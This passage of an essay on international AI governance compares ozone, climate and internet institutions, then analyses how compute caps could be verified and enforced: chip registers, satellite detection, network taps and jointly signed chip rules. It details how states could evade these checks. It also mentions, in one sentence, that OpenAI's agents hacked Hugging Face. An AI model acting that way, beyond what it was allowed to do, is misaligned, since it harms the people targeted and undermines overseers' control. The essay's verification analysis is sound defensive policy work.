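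A more basic difference was that the United States also had much stronger incentives to support the ozone treaty. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports American estimates from the time. Following the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If it made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,363 billion. For the Kyoto Protocol, one estimate was $325 billion in American costs and only $12 billion in benefits. These figures depend on disputed assumptions, but the contrast is too large for those assumptions to account for it. The United States, the most powerful country, would have gained by giving up CFCs whatever others did, so it was willing to lead and to threaten countries that stayed out. It had no comparable reason to support Kyoto, and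 no voting procedure would have given it one.

### Approving the science line by line

Both treaties also relied on scientists to persuade governments that the danger was real. For the climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, does this. Its reports run to thousands of pages, but most officials read only the summary for policymakers, which governments have to approve line by line.

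The scientists write a draft, and governments send in comments. Delegates then meet for a week or more and go through the text on a screen, one sentence at a time. They can propose clearer or more cautious wording, and the scientists can reject any change that contradicts the full report. The chair moves on when nobody objects. If delegates remain divided, they may cut the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote.

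The main benefit of having governments approve the findings is that they find it harder to dispute them later. In 2021 all of them, including Saudi Arabia, approved the statement that human influence on the climate is "unequivocal". But approval does not oblige governments to act on a finding, or even to support the report afterwards. At Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a report whose summary their own delegates had approved two months earlier.

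The process can also remove useful information. In 2014 governments cut charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, because some feared the charts would weaken their position in the coming Paris negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them. Approval meetings often run late, and delegates from poor countries may have to leave before the end. Governments can hold up the schedule too, and in 2024 and 2025 they repeatedly failed to agree on when the next major reports should appear.

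For AI, the delay would be a bigger problem than the weaker wording. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full set of reports, and a description of frontier AI would be out of date within months. A body such as the UN's scientific panel on AI could publish its findings without government approval and ask governments to endorse only a few conclusions that change slowly, such as whether developers can reliably control their most capable models. Governments would be somewhat less committed politically to findings they hadn't argued over line by line, but they would be discussing current systems.

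### Which treaty does AI resemble?

Frontier AI has some features of each problem.

| Feature of frontier AI | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Ozone | A few companies build the leading models, and even fewer make the chips |
| Inputs that governments can withhold | Ozone | A country outside a treaty could lose access to advanced chips |
| Wide economic use | Climate | Businesses in most industries would feel strict limits |
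| Doubtful substitutes | Climate | Smaller models can do many jobs, but not provide a military lead |
| Cost of acting alone | Climate | The leading countries expect to fall behind if they slow down |

Advanced AI has few enough producers to make an ozone-style treaty workable, but the United States and China do not yet have the incentive that the United States had in 1987. They might acquire it if they came to believe that racing endangered them even when they were ahead. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 helped change opinion on CFCs. Other scientists could repeat the measurement, and it showed damage before the worst harm had occurred. To have a similar effect, a warning about superintelligence would have to be as hard to dispute and arrive while there was still time to respond.

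Poorer countries would also have less bargaining power over AI than they had over ozone. China and India won the ozone fund because they could have undone other countries' cuts by producing more ozone-depleting chemicals. Most developing countries cannot build a frontier model, so the leading AI states have less reason to pay for their cooperation. India might be an exception, as might countries that could host large data centres for companies trying to avoid the rules.

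The adjustment procedure is the easiest part to copy. Any limit on training would need regular changes as algorithms improve, and the treaty would always be out of date if each change had to go back to national parliaments. Members could list what the body may adjust, such as the size of a permitted training run, and reserve for themselves the power to add new subjects. They could also replace the separate majorities of developing and developed countries with separate majorities of states that host frontier developers and states that don't.

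The effect would depend on which countries counted as hosts. If only the United States and China did, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If Britain, France, Canada and South Korea counted too, any four of the six would be a majority, and neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone. Because their vetoes would depend on how the treaty defined a frontier developer, that definition could become its most contested provision.

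## What does internet governance show?

Governments negotiate the rules on climate and ozone, but engineers, companies and non-profit organisations manage most of the protocols, names and numbers that the internet's networks need to share. Protocols are rules for formatting and sending data. The names and numbers must be unique so that each message has only one possible destination. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the names and numbers.

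No treaty created either organisation, and neither can force a network to cooperate. To find a website, an internet provider's computers rely on the root zone, a list that shows where to find the records for each web address ending, such as .com or .fr. ICANN manages the list, but providers choose to use it. A provider that switched to a rival list would risk sending its customers to different websites from everyone else.

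### Rough consensus

Anyone can join an IETF working group, and most of the work happens by email. The groups do not vote, partly because the IETF has no formal members and so no way to determine who should have a vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how they are supposed to decide by rough consensus instead.

1. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why.
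2. The group examines each objection. It can change the proposal, convince the objector, or decide that fixing the problem would cost too much.
3. If the objector still disagrees, the chair judges whether the group has properly considered the objection and answered it. If so, the chair can declare "rough consensus" and move on.
4. The objector can appeal.

An objection therefore needs an answer, but the objector does not have to like it. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people want to publish a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, an engineer loses an argument about an algorithm and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to email their support. The chair asks them for new information, receives none, and can declare rough consensus against them. When a group meets in person, the chair may ask people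 to hum for or against an idea. The hum shows where to start the discussion, and it looks less like a vote than a show of hands does.

Resnick wrote partly to complain that, in practice, chairs were treating hums as votes. He warns that some people drop a valid objection because they are tired of arguing. The method also gives the chair a lot of power.

At the UN, by contrast, a government can block consensus without giving a reason. An AI body could use rough consensus for technical questions, such as how to measure the computing power used in a training run. It would be much less useful for setting the cap on that power. If China objected that a cap would leave it weaker than the United States, no engineer could prove it wrong, and if the chair declared the objection answered anyway, China might leave.

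### Who controls names and numbers

ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, founded in 1998. Power within it is divided among three main bodies.

| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 16 voting directors: eight from a nominating committee, seven from technical, commercial and user groups, and the president | Takes most final decisions |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | Governments | Advises the board, which needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject advice that no government formally opposed |
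| Empowered Community | Five groups: address registries, managers of national domains, interests in other domains such as .com, individual users, and governments | Can remove directors, reject budgets and refuse changes to the most important bylaws |

The Empowered Community dates from 2016. Until then, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved every change. In 2014 the department offered to give up this role, provided that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation took it over. The contract ended on 1 October 2016.

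ICANN's community had to find another way to hold the board to account. ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers, including recalling the whole board and demanding an independent review. According to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry, a decision needs at least three of the five groups in favour and no more than one against, so no single group, including the governments, can block it.

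The community can sometimes stop a board proposal without voting on it. In 2024 the board wanted a bylaw that would let ICANN switch off its accountability procedures in some circumstances. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*, reported that the board was set to drop it because the Empowered Community would not pass it. A narrower version, covering only a $220 million grant programme, was likely to replace it.

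Ordinary internet users have much less control over ICANN. BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members* notes that directors owe their duties to ICANN, not to the groups that nominated them, and that users cannot vote them out in a general election.

### The dispute over .amazon

An argument about one domain shows how much power this leaves to governments.

1. In 2012 Amazon applied to run .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the region.
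2. They needed consensus in the Governmental Advisory Committee to give their objection full weight. The United States at first opposed them but declared itself neutral in July 2013, and the committee advised ICANN to reject the application.
3. ICANN's board did so in May 2014. It could have rejected the advice instead, if it gave its reasons.
4. Amazon took the case to an independent panel. In July 2017 a majority of the panel found that the board had deferred to the governments without establishing a good public-policy reason of its own, and told it to reconsider.
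5. ICANN tried to arrange a deal between Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon region, but they could not agree.
6. In May 2019 the board let the application go ahead. It turned down Colombia's request to reconsider, and .amazon joined the root zone in 2020.

The United States could have blocked the committee's advice at the second step by formally objecting. The board could have blocked the domain at the last step, though Amazon could then have gone back to the panel. The eight countries could not block the domain, even together. Their defeat helps explain why some governments dislike a system in which they advise a US-based corporation.

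### The vote in Dubai

Governments had already tried to gain a larger role through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In December 2012, the ITU held a conference in Dubai to update a 1988 telecommunications treaty. The organisers had promised to work by consensus. But on the evening before the signing, Iran called a vote on a line in the preamble about states' access to telecommunications and won 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions.

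Of the 144 states that could sign the treaty, 89 signed in Dubai and 55 did not, according to the ITU. China, Russia and Brazil signed. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia refused, and eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reports that they objected to extending the treaty to the internet. CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012) says that negotiators had greatly weakened the disputed parts, but these governments wanted no mention of the internet in the text. Not all 55 non-signatories opposed the treaty, since many delegations said they wanted to consult their capitals first.

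The majority gained very little from the new rules. A country that stayed out remained under the 1988 treaty, which also governed its dealings with the countries that joined. Signatories could apply the new rules among themselves but could not use them to change how American companies or ICANN ran the internet.

### Consensus on cyber-attacks

UN talks on cyber-security began in 1998, after a Russian initiative. For years, small groups of government experts met in private and reported only if they all agreed. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts four consensus reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2015 report set out eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking infrastructure that the public depends on. Later working groups were open to every UN member. The last of them agreed on its final report in July 2025, after four years and eleven week-long sessions. That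 report created a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism.

Governments have often ignored the norms. Meyer points to the apparently widespread practice of planting malware in rivals' power grids and water systems. The talks have still had some practical results, such as a directory of officials and technical experts whom governments can contact after an incident.

The new forum also decides by consensus, and its members have trouble agreeing even on procedure. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the chair proposed to appoint the leaders of two working groups herself. Russia, with support from China, Iran and others, insisted that all members approve the appointments by consensus (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*). EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* says the dispute continued at the July session.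 Making the forum permanent has also removed the deadline that used to push governments towards agreement.

Russia called for legally binding agreements at that session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Under a consensus rule, such agreements would bind Russia only if it had accepted them.

### The 2025 review

The World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005, led to the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society meet but take no binding decisions. When the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in December 2025, some governments wanted the forum to have a separate track for states to negotiate recommendations.

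The review nearly failed. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, written by a supporter of the existing system, describes how the two ambassadors in charge sent out a draft that would pass unless someone objected by a deadline. Governments challenged 55 of its 127 paragraphs. They also rejected a second compromise, so the president of the General Assembly put together a final text overnight, which passed by consensus on 17 December. The United States had considered calling a vote, but American technology organisations urged it to keep supporting the forum, and it listed its objections instead.

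The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and said that internet governance must remain "multi-stakeholder". It called for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" rather than a separate track for states. But governments negotiated the text without the other stakeholders, who were not allowed to attend even as silent observers.

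### Coordination and restraint

Engineers had an easier kind of problem than diplomats, so comparing their records does not show that only engineers can govern a technology. The IETF asks network operators to make their networks compatible, which they want anyway, while the UN, through its cyber-security norms, asks governments to give up attacks that might be useful to them.

If a network with 5 per cent of the world's internet users adopts a protocol that no other network understands, its users lose contact with the other 95 per cent, while everyone else loses contact with only 5 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from, by contrast, a state that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage.

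| Arrangement | What happens to the one that leaves | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Reaches 5% of users instead of 100% | Reach 95% instead of 100% |
| Restraint on AI | Gets 4 instead of 3 | Get 0 instead of 3 |

Anyone who leaves a shared internet protocol mostly hurts themselves, so a body that coordinates protocols can survive without inspectors or penalties. A body that limits AI probably needs them, because anyone who abandons the limits mostly hurts those who keep to them.

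Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, limiting AI looks more like adopting a common internet protocol, because a state that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. But a developer that secretly trains a model above the cap loses nothing until somebody notices, whereas a network that stops using the common protocol is cut off at once, and anyone trying to reach it notices.

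The internet also has problems of restraint, which its institutions have handled less well. Attackers can flood a website with traffic that carries false return addresses. Networks can block such traffic before it leaves, as the IETF recommended in 2000, but the benefit goes mainly to other networks' customers, and many networks still do not block it.

ICANN has also avoided using its position to punish anyone. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying its mission did not include sanctions. If it had agreed, China and others would have had a strong reason to set up their own root zone. An AI authority could not stay neutral in this way, because its main job would be to refuse things powerful members wanted.

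### Standards and incident reports for AI

Some parts of AI governance resemble internet governance. AI agents need common ways to connect to software and to one another, and a company that uses its own incompatible method loses customers. Safety institutes in different countries also benefit from describing their tests the same way, because each can then use the others' results. An open body like the IETF could manage such standards, and the United States and China could both take part without much trust in each other.

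A safety standard can contain both rules that coordinate companies and rules that restrain them, however. Developers gain from a common method for measuring whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but each may still prefer that a rival's model fail rather than its own. A standards body that also sets a pass mark is restraining companies, and should expect them to resist much harder.

In incident reporting, too, it is easier to agree on common labels than to get companies to disclose problems. Since 1999, computer security experts have used a shared catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that everybody can tell which flaw a warning refers to. People use the numbers because they are convenient, but a common number gives a company no reason to reveal a flaw it would rather hide. An AI company that reports an accident may face lawsuits and bad publicity,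 while its competitors learn from the report without taking those risks.

*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes requiring companies to report serious incidents to a shared international registry within a fixed period. It also treats the UN's cyber talks as a warning, because their norms are still voluntary after two decades.

US aviation uses a less forceful method. Pilots can report many unintentional mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar promise of leniency could make AI companies more willing to report near misses, but it would be harder to defend after an accident that hurt people. Even a very good registry would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

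### Who can afford to take part?

Critics say that open participation mostly benefits people with money and time. The IETF meets for a week three times a year, and attending in person requires paying for registration and travel. It has held more than 120 meetings since 1986, one of them in South America and none in Africa. McQuistin and colleagues' *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) shows that North Americans' share of IETF document authors fell from about three quarters in 2001 to less than half in 2020, but Europeans account for most of the change. The Internet Society told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that around 2.2 billion people still lack a meaningful internet connection (Digital Watch, *Afternoon session*, 2025).

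Defenders of the IETF reply that its email lists are free and that people who cannot afford the fee for online attendance can ask for a waiver. Rough consensus also stops a rich company from winning by sending more people. This is a good answer to vote-buying, but the company can still pay experts to follow a discussion for years, write the drafts and answer every objection, while a volunteer in Nairobi has to do the same work in their spare time.

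Another reply is that UN forums also exclude some participants. They give every country a seat, but any state can object to an organisation that wants to attend the cyber-security talks. Canada and Chile proposed, with support from 42 states, that a majority vote should settle such disputes. Meyer says resistance from some governments defeated the idea. An objecting state now has to tell the chair, but it doesn't have to give its reasons.

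Funding participants can reduce the imbalance. At one meeting of the Global Mechanism in March 2026, 34 of the 68 speakers were women, many of whom came through a fellowship programme, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. An AI body could also pay for participants from poorer countries, much as the Global Assembly paid its members.

Fellowships would do less to limit the influence of AI companies, which have most of the expertise and would also have to obey the rules. Rival makers of network equipment can all gain from a protocol that connects their machines, but an AI company might gain more by persuading a working group that a safety test is too strict. AI companies' engineers should be able to give evidence but should not chair the group that decides whether their objections have been answered.

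## Could compliance be verified and enforced?

To catch a secret training run, an inspector would need to know where large stocks of AI chips are, whether the chips are training a model or only running one, how much computation the training has used, and what the finished model can do.

Counting chips is the simplest of these tasks, at least when the owner declares them. Telling training from ordinary use is harder, and evaluating the model is harder still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the developer was using. These difficulties are one reason so many proposals limit computation instead of dangerous abilities.

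### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest details. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

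No international register of chips exists yet. Koopmanschap and Barten use the research institute Epoch AI's public count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But a chip's owner may be known when its location is not, and Epoch has identified the sites of only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggling or false reports that working chips are broken could also defeat a register.

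Governments can search for undeclared sites by satellite without anyone's permission. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment, but small sites don't need unusual cooling. The training times below assume Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent running at full speed. Real training runs might take two or three times as long.

| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | Time to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP (MacAskill's limit) |
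|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

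Satellites would therefore help to enforce a limit like MacAskill's, but not one as low as MIRI's. A government could also disguise a larger site, perhaps by putting it inside an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The very largest sites would be much harder to hide. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, will need a few thousand construction workers and as much electricity as Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

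### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could start work almost immediately if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that they count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras can show that chips have stayed in place, but not what they are computing.

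To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors need records. A data centre's operator would log its jobs and show that too little computing time was left over for such a run. The records would have to be nearly complete. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations at full speed. If the operator accounted for 95 per cent of them, the other 5 per cent would be $1.3 \times 10^{24}$, enough to exceed MIRI's cap.

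The operator might also falsify the records. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how a rival government could check the records without seeing any secrets.

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes through the data centre's cables.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The rival gets only the hashes, while the operator keeps the records.
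3. The rival later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching records into a sealed computer system.
4. That system runs the jobs again and discloses only what the two sides agreed in advance, such as whether the job was a permitted one.

A cheat would have to get every false record past these checks, whereas the rival needs to catch only one.

In a draft design, Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and takes weeks or months to install. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01 per cent of the site's cost, which would be about $3 million for the $32 billion Abilene site. Taps inside the building have to handle far more data.

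The AI Futures Project, which has proposed Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China, is similarly optimistic. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, puts the initial cost at several billion dollars, plus an extra 0.1 to 1 per cent for each new data centre. But much of the engineering has not started. Amodo Design, a firm making prototypes for the plan, rated only four of 17 areas of work as active, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the devices.

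False alarms would be another problem. The system would screen millions of jobs a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce a few mismatches daily. Inspectors who got used to dismissing these as faults could miss real cheating, but if they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

Sensors could provide a separate check by measuring how much current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports laboratory measurements on an Nvidia H200, including some of training hidden within other work. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to identify training from such measurements if a government was determined to disguise it.

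People may be the most useful source of evidence about compliance for now. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three of these rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and need little new technology. A determined government could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

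The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the project. If each of 500 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 99 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. A government could reduce the chance further by choosing loyal staff and punishing informers. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, for 18 years after he exposed its nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

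### Chips that accept only jointly signed rules

Devices built into chips could enforce a limit as well as monitor compliance with it. Some AI chips already have security features that stop them from starting with unauthorised software, but these may not withstand a government with physical access to the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would let the chip work only under rules that an agreed group of governments had cryptographically signed. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, so the governments would have to keep renewing them.

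Suppose that the five signers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a change | If only China refuses | If China and the US refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Passes | Passes |

If a change needs $k$ of $n$ signatures, it takes $n - k + 1$ refusals to block it. Aarne and Petrie give $n - k$, which is one too few. Their basic design requires every signature, because a majority could otherwise write rules that hurt one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only it uses. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for the same reason.

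Now suppose every change needs all five signatures, the current training cap expires on 31 March, and every signer except China wants a lower one. China refuses to sign. If the rules expired, all five signers' chips would stop working, so China could demand almost anything in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority, here any three signers, extend the old rules. The cap would stay the same, and China could not shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign.

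But the other four could refuse the extension, since China cannot supply three signatures by itself. If the designers had included a baseline, every chip would then return to it, which might let chips run existing models but not train new frontier ones. The four would lose frontier training too, so their threat to refuse would be believable only if they preferred the baseline to the current cap.

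Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because later rules could not take away the computing it allows. They also say the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major powers would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The signers could also cheat. All five might agree on a lower cap, and three of them could then secretly extend the old rules for some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which rules they were using, but a government might claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit.

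Devices could also be sabotaged at the factory. If inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished devices, a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones would still have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the technology in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Rival governments would need much longer to become confident that it had no hidden flaws.

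The signatures also control only chips that have the second processor. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could start producing them without that processor. The design is therefore least dependable for China, where it is most needed.

### Ways round the limits

Better algorithms could gradually make most of these methods ineffective. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today is large enough for satellites to spot. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same run would need about 1,100 chips in two years and about 120 in four, which would nearly fit in a shipping container.

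Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help those with the most chips, so the leading models will stay ahead and can help defend against weaker ones. That is a good answer for a treaty that only monitors the frontier, but a treaty that tries to stop everybody from reaching a certain level of capability would also have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, covering both covert projects and declared organisations. These checks would probably be less reliable than counting chips, because a better training method may fit in a few pages of mathematics.

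Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still send out a model's answers, but not the much larger amounts of data it would need to share in training.

Openly released models pose a different problem because nobody can recall them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes how China, partly because of US export controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap models that are close to the frontier. An agreement could ban further releases, but the best open model already released would remain available. Compute limits would only partly address this. Improving that model or running it on a large scale still takes chips, but 100 chips at full speed could reach even MIRI's lower cap on further training in twelve days.

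Existing chips are easier to deal with, as long as a few large companies own most of them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, after which some owners would return their chips to have the second processor added. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, since a company or government could hardly collect enough of them unnoticed. About a million data-centre chips might remain unaccounted for. In one place, they would draw about a gigawatt and satellites would almost certainly find them, but they might escape detection if they were divided among several hundred sites.

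A secret military project could use chips like these. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and argues that a covert project could not keep pace with open projects. But 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, which at full speed could reach MIRI's cap in under an hour and a half and MacAskill's limit in two months. A covert project of that size would soon take the lead if the open projects were halted, though it would fall behind if they kept advancing.

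Countries would have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies to detect violations, because few governments would let foreigners search their military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that serious effort could make data centres verifiable within a few years, but that AI in weapons and mobile devices would be much harder to check.

Governments will also suspect the inspectors of spying. Designs such as Cankaya's are meant to prevent spying by keeping confidential data inside the building, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to re-run jobs without either side having to trust the other's hardware. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two sides must still trust the initial declarations and the inspectors, and trust each other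 not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

Verification equipment cannot remove the need for trust, but governments do not need complete trust to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, while still spying on each other. It would help if rival governments developed the equipment together. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

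### Who would punish the United States or China?

If inspectors proved a violation, other countries could withhold chips, close their markets, impose sanctions or use force. Any of these might work against a medium-sized country if the United States and China agreed on it, but they are much less promising against either of them.

The United States could be denied chips only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea stopped their companies from supplying it. All three rely on American military support, and the most advanced chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, contain American parts. The United States would also keep the chips it already had. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, say that it dominates data-centre construction and that its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026.

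The United States and its allies already restrict China's access to advanced chips. The researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power but that their best models were behind American ones by "several months or more". Because China already cannot buy these chips freely, threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Offering to sell them might persuade China to accept a treaty, but the seller could not take them back if China later broke it. Chips that stopped working without a renewed signature would solve this, but China would be reluctant to depend on chips that foreign governments could disable.

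The European Union is the jurisdiction most likely to close its market to American AI companies, but it would face retaliation. When it fined Google nearly €3 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Closing a market is also a weak threat against China, because people can download openly released Chinese models without buying anything.

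Financial sanctions work best for the United States, because other countries need its currency and banks. No other government could do it comparable harm, and both the United States and China can veto UN sanctions against themselves. The United States could impose its own sanctions on China, but China can retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars and weapons, and the two governments later agreed to a truce.

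The last resort in Scher and colleagues' draft is to disrupt a dangerous project, which only the United States and China could attempt against each other. A cyber-attack on a data centre would be less dangerous than a missile strike, but either could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

The most believable penalty for cheating by the United States or China is that the other would resume its own training, provided it found out in time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China would still have time to respond if inspectors noticed a secret American project within a few weeks, but if they took a year, it might be too far behind for its threat to matter. Other countries could not make the same threat. If Kenya or Chile discovered cheating, it could do little except publish the evidence.

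## Which governments would accept such a body?

The United States and China would both have to consent to a cap on frontier AI, since nobody else could do much to punish either of them for breaking it. During 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and to work on a way of warning each other about serious incidents, but not to limit what either could build. Dozens of smaller countries made non-binding calls for more than that.

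### What Washington rejects

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The American position on institutions had not changed since February, even though OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in between.

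President Trump objects to strict AI rules of any kind, domestic or international. On 19 November he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control superintelligence and would not allow them. Yet in an interview after meeting President Xi Jinping that day, he said they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they "didn't get into the definition".

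The United States still attends meetings on AI safety. Its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined one that President Macron held on 9 November, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the US government did not sign the resulting declaration.

The United States may object mainly to bodies in which other countries could outvote it. A deal with China alone, in which each side could veto any change, would probably not count as "global governance" in Kratsios's sense. It would still be hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks, because a cap on training is a very strong regulation.

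### What China supports

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, and its aims include making AI safe and promoting global governance. The report mentions no inspections or limits on training. It also doesn't give the voting rule or the number of ratifications the agreement needs, so it doesn't show whether China could block a decision alone.

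In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

China has some reason to be the more willing of the two. It has far fewer advanced chips, so a cap on the size of each training run would narrow the American lead. A freeze on each country's total number of chips would preserve that lead, and China would probably resist it for the same reason Pakistan resists a freeze on bomb material. Neither Xi's statement nor WAICO's stated aims would require China to let foreigners into a data centre, and its response to a demand for such access would be much better evidence of its intentions.

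### Did the November talks take place?

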